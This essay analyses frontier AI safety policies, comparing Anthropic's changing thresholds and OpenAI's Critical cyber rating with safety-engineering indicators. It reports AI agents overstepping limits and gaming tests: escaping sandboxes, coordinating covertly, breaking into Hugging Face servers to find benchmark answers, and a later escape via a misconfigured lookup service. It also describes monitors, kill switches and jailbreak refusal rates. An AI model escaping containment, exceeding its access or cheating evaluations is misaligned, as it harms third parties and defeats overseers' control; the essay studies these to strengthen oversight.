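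The larger change was in the response. Anthropic had described the earlier policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3.0 contains no such general promise, but it keeps the safeguards already in place.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must estimate the overall risk, cover some models used only internally, and explain why the benefits justify continuing. The company also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals against which it would grade itself. It called these goals ambitious but achievable, and said they were not hard commitments.

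Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Karnofsky, who had earlier made the public case for if-then commitments, led the rewrite. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, reports Karnofsky's view that the highest security standards are not yet achievable and that sufficient regulation does not look likely.

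They also report the argument that Anthropic had a reason not to declare a threshold crossed under the old policy, because doing so would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause. This could have given the public a false picture of the risk. A robotaxi company that had to ground its fleet after six incidents would likewise have a reason to decide that the sixth didn't count. Two ways to get an honest assessment are to make the required response less burdensome and to have someone else do the assessment.

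Some critics lost trust in Anthropic over the change because the company had let people believe its promise to pause was binding. Williams and Freund thought the company was now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a credible alarm that might have moved governments to act, but a report in which the company finds the risk too high and justifies continuing anyway would not. They also worried that other companies might weaken their own policies and skip the new reports. They argued that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, and that it could also have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum number of safety staff.

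Williams and Freund still came to favor the new version on balance. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and keeping the promise while relying on the footnote would have tempted the company to argue that the risk it added was small. Their conclusion about the pause is reasonable. Competition doesn't explain nearly as well why Anthropic dropped the duty to write a case about misalignment, since writing one need not slow a company down much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still sets out an argument about misalignment in eight main claims, but the policy no longer requires such an argument before the company goes ahead.

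### Two more changes to the definition

Readers soon noticed that the new wording, "compress two years into one", could mean doubling the overall rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, version 3.1 specified the rate of progress. The choice mattered because Anthropic's heaviest users already believed that AI had doubled their productivity. But it was a fair reading of the original threshold, which was based on progress rather than output per person.

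Version 3.1 also gave two ways to cross the threshold. The first was for the models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second was for the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. For the second, automated research also had to be plausibly a substantial cause, so that progress could accelerate further if the trend continued.

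Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, made the second way of meeting the threshold more restrictive. Progress now also has to be twice as fast as the fastest rate Anthropic saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. Further acceleration has to seem likely, whereas before it only had to be possible.

Suppose, for example, that progress before AI helped was never faster than 9-fold a year, that a chip shortage would now hold it to 4-fold without AI, and that AI raises it to 16-fold. This crosses the threshold under the April wording, because 16 is 4 squared. Under the July wording, progress would have to reach 81-fold, or 9 squared. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that there may be no runaway if other factors keep slowing progress as fast as AI speeds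 it up. The reasoning is coherent, but it means the threshold is crossed later. In this example, AI has already doubled the pace, and only the chip shortage hides the effect. If the shortage ended, progress could jump with little warning.

The August Risk Report was the first to use the July definition. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but estimated the speed-up at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold.

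### METR's estimate of the acceleration

Neither tests nor surveys had given a reliable answer, so METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

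The main measurement used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

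The interval includes the threshold value of two, so it is unclear from this measurement whether Anthropic has crossed it. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above two. Other reasonable choices about the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

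The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its size. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. The public can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence might help other AI developers move faster.

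Even the central estimate doesn't clearly meet the policy's definition, which requires progress to be double the rate it would have without AI, as well as double the fastest earlier rate. Suppose that progress is running at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, it would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate, so the ratio is only 2/1.2, or about 1.7. But AI was probably already helping somewhat before October 2025, which would mean that the old rate was inflated and the true ratio is higher.

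*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares METR's findings with the July wording and concludes that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Under the policy, it also matters whether the acceleration is likely to continue. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) stresses METR's finding that there were no bottlenecks in sight. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for this finding too, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

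### A threshold met on expected progress

Anthropic announced its conclusion about the threshold in filings for investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In early November it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it stated that it had met it. The company based this conclusion on its general pace of progress and on the abilities it expected later models to have, not on observations of the models it already had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic did not consider the threshold met for that model, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card assessed a particular model, while the November 10 statement was about where the company's research is heading.

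Acting on an expectation makes sense for this indicator, because a rate of progress can be measured only after the progress has happened. METR needed about a year of scores for even a rough estimate. A company that waited for a precise figure would learn of a dramatic acceleration when it was already well under way. The announcement also fits the argument about incentives, because Anthropic declared the crossing when it could have justified waiting on the evidence available. The declaration is less impressive than it would have been under the old policy, since it now obliged the company to do little.

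The table shows what version 3.4 attaches to the threshold.

| Action | Status under the policy |
|---|---|
| Run ambitious research projects on security | Planned; the first projects began by April 2026 |
| Log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems | Planned |
| Assess systematically whether the models behave as intended | Planned |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside bounty hunters can | Planned; reached in October 2026 for one set of filters |
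| Obtain a full outside review of a Risk Report | Required if redactions keep readers from judging the risk |
| Delay development and deployment | Required in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Delay in any other situation | Optional |

Most of the plans come from the Roadmap, so Anthropic was already working on them and could change them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the jailbreak goal about three months early, using an automated system. Anthropic compared this system with the bounty hunters who attacked its biological weapons filters. The policy refers more broadly to the company's safeguards, so the jailbreak goal covered only part of what the policy describes.

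Anthropic must delay if it has, or will soon have, a model above the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It can continue only once it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own protections are weaker than theirs. These conditions don't cover the most worrying situation, in which a careless competitor is close behind. In that case the policy leaves the decision to Anthropic, which has written that it would "strongly consider" pausing even when it doesn't have to.

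On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced such a delay in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay appears to have been voluntary, because its stated purpose fits the company's freedom to pause better than either of the mandatory cases, which depend on evidence about competitors.

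Smaller-scale research continued during the six-week delay, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Its value therefore depends mostly on how much the company improves its security and alignment during those six weeks. Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic had crossed the upper level, it would have needed security against theft by states before going ahead, unless it used the footnote. Any delay would have lasted until the safeguards were in place, rather than for a fixed period.

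### How a safety engineer would judge the changes

Suppose the robotaxi company with the kerb fleet has had five incidents in a year, and a sixth would ground its cars. It then announces that it will count an incident only if two wheels leave the road, and that after the sixth it will publish a report instead of grounding the fleet. The new definition may be better and the report may be useful, but an assessor would ask why the company hadn't thought of these changes when the count was zero, and how many incidents there would have been under the old definition.

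By this standard, some of Anthropic's changes look worse than others. The April clarification passes, because the threshold had measured the rate of progress from the start. The July change has a good technical reason, but it also raised the threshold one week before the date of the models that the next Risk Report assessed. The removal of the lower level in February is the hardest to defend, because Anthropic had just admitted that it was struggling to rule that level out, and under its own rules failing to rule it out would have counted as crossing it. The practical loss was limited, since the required security was already in place and the company continued to write about misalignment. In a safety case for a car, though, engineers who found a claim hard to support could delete it only if they had evidence that the car was safe without it.

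There are also reasons to be more lenient with Anthropic than with a carmaker. Engineers know what it means for a car to mount a kerb, but nobody had tried to define a dangerous acceleration of research. A company that kept a bad first definition would be measuring the wrong thing. Even under UL 4600, developers are expected to revise their indicators when the system changes. Anthropic also publishes its old policies and a log of changes, which outsiders need to make this comparison.

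A developer can revise an indicator without losing its warning if it keeps reporting the old measure alongside the new one for a while. Anthropic could state in each Risk Report whether its models had crossed the thresholds of March 2025 and April 2026 as well as the current one. If the models had crossed both earlier thresholds but not the current one, readers would know that the change in wording explained the result. They can't work this out themselves while most of the important evidence is redacted.

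## OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold and the Hugging Face incident

Anthropic reworded its research threshold several times before declaring the threshold met. OpenAI kept the wording of its highest cyber threshold and declared on September 1, 2026 that a model called Astra had met it. By then, other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

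### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three dangerous abilities: helping with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It concerns harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each ability has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes existing routes to such harm considerably more dangerous, and one at the Critical level could open an unprecedented route. The table shows the two levels for hacking.

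| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or carry out new kinds of attack by itself |
| Required during development | Security controls, plus safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use inside the company | Sufficient safeguards whether or not OpenAI plans a release, and a halt until it has specified the standard they must meet |
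| Required before release | Strong safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently |

A model meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold if, with no human involved, it can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems in real use. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and a hardened system is one that its owners have deliberately protected. A model also meets the threshold if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and execute "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". The threshold doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how to test whether a system is "hardened".

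OpenAI runs automated tests and sets a score for each in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a threshold. If a model reaches that score, experts can investigate further. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which senior management can accept or reject, so a high score alone doesn't settle the rating. Unlike the cyber threshold, the Critical threshold for AI research includes a number, which brings it closer to an engineer's indicator. One sign of a Critical model is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator.

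When OpenAI wrote the framework in April 2025, it had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. It promised to halt development of any such model until it had specified those safeguards, and expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold.

The High level caused a dispute first. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyber, and critics accused the company of skipping the required safeguards against misaligned behaviour. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, OpenAI replied that these safeguards apply only to models that can also work independently for long periods, and said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could. The critics had the better reading, because the framework mentions long-range autonomy when it describes the risk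 but does not make it a condition for the safeguards.

### The incident in July

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, without the safeguards in its public products. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents (copies of a model, each working on a task) that got stuck on these looked for answers elsewhere. They found ways onto the internet and shared discoveries through an improvised message board. They then broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the damage to an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol, which OpenAI had recently released and rated High, also took part.

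An agent first reached the internet without permission on May 26, during training, and an internal team noticed such behaviour around that time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced a security tool's June 27 alert to the message board but decided that the evaluation could continue. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI's security team closed the routes it knew about and removed exposed credentials, and testing resumed. By July 8 agents were back on the internet. They first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers on July 11 and extended their access over the next two days.

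Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company made it public on July 16. OpenAI did not yet know that its models were responsible. A separate alert on July 19 led OpenAI's engineers to the agents, which had meanwhile gained control of part of the company's research network. The engineers connected the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21 and called the incident unprecedented. According to Axios, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

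None of this improved the agents' scores. Most of them had already obtained the answers by cheating, but they had read the public version of the benchmark and believed the grader would also check their method, which OpenAI's version did not do. The scores therefore did not reflect the most dangerous thing the models did during the test, although OpenAI relies on such tests to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

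### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold gave no warning of the Hugging Face incident. On August 7, almost four weeks after agents got into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI announced for the first time that a model might have reached the threshold. That model, Astra, was not involved in the incident.

The High level gave a warning, but it didn't lead to enough protection. Since February, OpenAI had been treating models as High for cyber, which meant preparing for the possibility that they could automate serious attacks. The framework also described the danger that a model could get past its sandbox, the isolated computer in which it runs, and so weaken OpenAI's control over every other risk. In much of its other work, OpenAI used software to check models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it didn't do so in these evaluations. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules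 after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI later concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Engineers knew about the incident when they improved the monitoring, so this result probably overstates how well it would detect an unfamiliar attack.

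A safety engineer would have started with the test environment. Its safety case would need the claim that models under test can't reach the internet, and the matching safety performance indicator (SPI) would count unauthorised connections, with a limit of zero. A single connection would show that the claim is false, so this SPI doesn't need the statistics used in the kerb example. Agents exceeded this limit more than six weeks before they entered Hugging Face's servers. An SPI violation at that point should have stopped the tests until engineers had found every route out.

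OpenAI's staff saw the violations but had no firm rule for how to respond, and what the team knew in May didn't reach the leaders who handled the July outage. Waymo took eight weeks to correct its school-bus fault in every car after the first known case, and OpenAI took about as long to discover the intrusion after the first unauthorised connection. But Waymo's engineers spent those weeks tracing and correcting a known kind of violation, while OpenAI resumed its tests after a partial repair. Agents were back online within days, a kind of recurrence that one of Ratiu and colleagues' meta-SPIs would count.

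Testing for dangerous abilities can itself create risk. To learn what an attacker could do with a model, OpenAI has to test a version that rarely refuses, so it removes some protections from a model whose abilities it doesn't yet know. The Tempe death also happened during testing. In both cases, the testers needed a safety case for the test as well as for the finished product.

OpenAI has since told its responders that, for the most severe alerts, they should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default on June 27, when staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation.

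### Whether the models in the incident were already Critical

The July incident falsified a claim about containment as clearly as a car driving past a stopped school bus falsifies a claim about that behaviour. It also raised the question of whether OpenAI had rated the models too low.

Several AI safety advocates told Nolan in July that the models appeared to have met the Critical threshold. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, pointed out that the models had worked independently over a weekend, tried different lines of attack and combined several zero-day exploits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked whether OpenAI disputed the rating and whether it would have Critical safeguards before going further. A Critical rating would have triggered OpenAI's promise to halt development.

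Johnson also gave the best argument against a Critical rating. The threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether those used in July included the most severe, such as ones that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system. One could also argue that a benchmark's hosting site may not be a hardened critical system. The alternative wording, about novel attacks, has no severity requirement. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so they had clearly devised the strategy themselves. The case for a Critical rating under that wording therefore depends mainly on whether the targets were hardened.

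OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about the rating and pointed to its ongoing review. On July 28 it promised to take the completed review to its Safety Advisory Group under the framework. On August 7 it repeated that Sol was High. On September 1 it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it had not rated the internal model Critical. OpenAI didn't explain why in its posts between those dates, but it called the incident a warning shot and conceded that some early signals should have triggered a faster response.

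### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, given the model's strong results in early tests and expert assessments. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor the model wherever it worked as an agent, including in training. This was a sensible response to an uncertain result, because OpenAI acted when it could no longer support the claim that Astra was below the threshold, without waiting for proof that Astra had reached it.

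OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the final rating on September 1. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test set from 20 recently disclosed ones. Astra did far better on this set than Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

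This is strong evidence of severe exploits, but a browser and an operating system are hardly "many" systems. OpenAI seems to have read the threshold cautiously for Astra, which makes its silence about the internal model harder to understand. It has not argued, as it reasonably could, that browsers and operating systems are much better protected than the systems the agents broke into in July, and that the agents had pooled their efforts over several days.

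An outside test had more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, used real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 39% of hard challenges, compared with 17% for Sol, and on 63% of easy ones, compared with 14%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier, Elite. These results are clearer evidence that ability increased greatly than that Astra reached any particular threshold.

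OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and declared its safeguards good enough for release on the same day. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to get around its cyber restrictions, up from 59% for Sol. In simulations based on the July incident, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

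The refusal rate could serve as a key control indicator (KCI), but OpenAI's post gives no minimum for it. The framework calls for an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, and without one outsiders can't tell whether 91.5% passes comfortably. If attempts were independent and one success were enough, an attacker who tried ten times would get past the refusals about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10). OpenAI also uses other software to screen conversations and accounts, but it published no figure for how well all the layers work together.

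### What prompted each pause

The actions that OpenAI took between July and October had different causes, and the framework required only some of them.

| Action | What prompted it | What the framework required |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down the internal model and paused research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, July | The incident | A review of the safeguards |
| Paused some frontier training for two weeks | Mainly the incident | A review of the safeguards |
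| Paused Astra work that lacked stricter security, from August 7 | The threshold | Safeguards during development, and possibly a full halt |
| Held back the largest planned training run until August 28 | The incident and the threshold | Safeguards, but no fixed delay |
| Limited access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, September 1 | The threshold | Sufficient safeguards, in a form OpenAI could choose |
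| Paused training and evaluation of the most capable models, September 20 to October 1 | Another containment failure | A review of the safeguards |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, cites the incident and the finding about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The two-week pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. In September, OpenAI linked that pause to the incident alone. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, so the response required substantial computing power even where training continued.

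Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown in Astra's development as a requirement of the framework. Part of the slowdown clearly was required, since any model forecast to reach the Critical level needs extra safeguards during development. But OpenAI let some Astra work continue under the new controls. This satisfies its promise to halt only if those controls already amounted to a Critical standard, and OpenAI had not yet written such a standard into the framework. On August 18 it was still planning the update that it had expected to make before any model reached this level. OpenAI could reply that on August 7 it had only failed to rule out a Critical rating, but by September 1 it could no longer make that argument and had to rely on the controls themselves.

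Management had more freedom over the other pauses. If OpenAI finds that its safeguards aren't working, the framework commits it to check the evidence and review the safeguards, but doesn't oblige it to stop training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying the company had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety. Helen Toner, a former board member, welcomed the August pause but argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards rather than set a fixed delay. The hold on the largest run came closer to what she proposed, because OpenAI resumed the run once the new requirements were in place.

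Less than four weeks after that run restarted, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* links the second pause to this September 20 escape and reports that a kill switch failed. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that it was the second pause in three months. An incident, rather than the capability threshold, again prompted the company to stop. The recurrence cast doubt on the summer's repairs, much as later school-bus violations cast doubt on Waymo's recall.

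During the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in training. By November, its frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. That stopping time could become a safety performance indicator (SPI) for the claim that staff can stop any run in time. OpenAI could collect the data through regular drills instead of waiting for another escape.

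### The network test in December

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, provided independent evidence for the Critical rating three months after OpenAI made it. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted way in, so a model has to find its own route. It is much harder than the small, weakly defended network that Claude Mythos Preview got through in April.

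GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, succeeded in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

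GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times in a row, which is enough to show that it wasn't just lucky. If its true success rate on this network were 78%, it would have had only a 5% chance of doing so. For GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded 11 times out of 11, the corresponding rate is 76%. More runs on the same network would make these figures more precise, but wouldn't show how the models would do on a different network.

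The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The result fits the wording about novel attacks well, because the models had to find and carry out a complete attack without human help. It is weaker evidence on the wording that requires exploits in many real systems. The simulation had no security team watching, and a mistake in its setup gave the models extra access at the start. In July, by contrast, people at Hugging Face detected the agents and stopped them.

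The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. That is the right way to test for a capability threshold, which concerns what a model can do if its protections fail, but it provides little evidence of what a member of the public could do with the released product. To judge that, testers would have to repeat the attack with the safeguards on and measure how often the safeguards stopped it.

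Sol's failures support OpenAI's decision to leave it at High, though they don't show what many agents could achieve by pooling their discoveries for days. The institute didn't test the internal model behind most of the July incident. Testing that model on Zero Energy would help to settle whether OpenAI had a Critical model before it recognised one, but OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it, so someone would first have to decide that the answer justified the risk of reactivating it.

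## Safety cases for frontier AI and the indicators attached to them

The guidelines OpenAI published during its September pause call for a structured safety argument before any frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues. Buhl and colleagues had proposed safety cases for frontier AI two years earlier, mainly for deciding whether to release a model.

### A safety case for one model

In the 2024 proposal, the developer writes a safety case before a major decision. A reviewer, typically independent, such as an outside auditor, checks it. The case then goes to the decision-maker, which could be the company's board or a regulator. Buhl and colleagues warn that neither companies nor regulators yet have enough capacity to review such cases well.

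OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a company-wide policy that applies to all its models that meet the definitions in California's law and the European Union's AI Act. A safety case for one of those models would describe how OpenAI trained it, who can use it and which safeguards it has. It could also make OpenAI's vague promise of "sufficient" safeguards for a Critical model more specific, by arguing that a particular model's safeguards meet that standard.

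Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a hypothetical model that anyone with a free account can use. They call the risk unacceptable if the model's chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more per year. They argue that the model cannot cause such an event. Experts identify the abilities it would need, and the evidence comes from the developer's tests, outside testers and forecasts of how much the model could improve after release. The sketch allows for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, plus some further training. If improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

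Nobody could check this objective against experience. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths, it would take about 30 million years of use without such an event to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below one in ten million. The case therefore depends on its argument and on indicators for more modest claims, which people can test. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and don't claim it would be sound.

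### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company expects that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of AI ability brings complexity that nobody designed. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's guidelines in detail.

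The case has to cover three kinds of protection. The first is in training, where developers should look for flawed tasks that reward cheating and track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. The second is containment, which means hardening the sandbox and the computers that host it, and paying for continual attempts to break out. The third is monitoring that catches a high share of the known kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what its agents do, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

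Once the training team has written its case, another member of staff writes a dissent. This person looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case. They include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

Individual vetoes are valuable only if the reviewers don't all make the same mistake. If three reviewers work independently and each has a 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, at least one will notice it 87.5% of the time. If they all rely on the training team's account, that figure could fall to nearly 50%. The written dissent helps because it gives them a second account to read.

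A frank dissent also needs an author who feels free to criticise colleagues. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they acted within the company's norms and that their dismissal made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute about other matters, but staff who fear for their jobs are unlikely to write frankly.

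Under one of two rules about pauses, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert affecting it within a set time. The other requires the company to have a plan for pausing every affected run at once if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. This second rule is close to what a safety engineer would want, because it covers the possibility that the safety case fails before anyone is harmed.

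凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports two further rules. Leaders responsible for a training run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading another model's work. A carmaker can replace faulty software throughout its fleet, but replacing a misaligned model would not undo any influence it has already had on its successors.

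OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and expected to change them over the following weeks.

### What was in operation by November

On November 18, OpenAI described the protections it was using at each stage of a model's life, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Both reviews assess the safeguards as well as the model.

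If monitoring detects during research that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts the security team and automatically stops the job. A central system called Control Room can halt a job within 35 seconds. It acts where the model runs, so it works even if the researchers' own program has no off switch. If Control Room fails, frontier models in research jobs stop producing output.

The automatic stop corrects a weakness OpenAI saw on September 20, when an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured service for looking up internet addresses. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after about two and a half hours.

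Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reports that OpenAI required staff to dismiss an alert or pause the run within 30 minutes. Unless staff had put the September alert in a less serious category, they missed that limit by roughly two hours.

### Testing the rules against the parts of an SPI

A safety performance indicator (SPI) needs a metric, a threshold and a claim that a breach would disprove. It is of little use without a planned response. The table applies this test to OpenAI's rules. The claims in the table are those the rules seem meant to protect, and a full safety case would need to include them explicitly.

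| Rule | Metric | Threshold | Claim | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge priority alerts | Time until someone acknowledges the alert | A time limit, with no figure reported | Staff react to serious alerts in time | Automatic pause |
| Keep training offline | Detected internet connections | One | Models in training can't reach the internet | Alert and automatic stop |
| Stop research jobs quickly | Time from the order to the end of output | 35 seconds | Staff can stop a job before it does serious harm | None reported for a slow stop |
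| Monitor for misbehaviour | Share of known kinds detected | "High", with no figure reported | Monitoring catches known kinds of misbehaviour | None reported for a low share |
| Act on new findings | None | A judgement that the case may no longer hold | The safety case is still valid | Pause of all affected runs |
| Review by senior leaders | None | One veto | The run is safe enough | The run doesn't go ahead |

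The rule on internet access has every part, including a response that doesn't require a meeting first. OpenAI could make it more informative by publishing the number of connections over time, which would show whether repairs had worked.

The rule on alerts has the right form but may measure the wrong thing. On September 20 a person started checking within minutes, so staff would have scored very well on how quickly they acknowledge alerts, even though the agent kept running for more than two hours. The time from detection to a complete stop would be a better metric because it also includes delays caused by indecision and switches that don't work.

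Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on how much a job can do in that time. OpenAI once put 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematics problem. If each agent took one action every five seconds, together they would take 70,000 actions before a halt took effect, compared with seven for a single agent. OpenAI attributes the delay to the way its system temporarily stores permissions, and is trying to reduce it to zero. The 35 seconds describes what the system can do at present, whereas an engineer would derive the limit from how much harm the claim allows.

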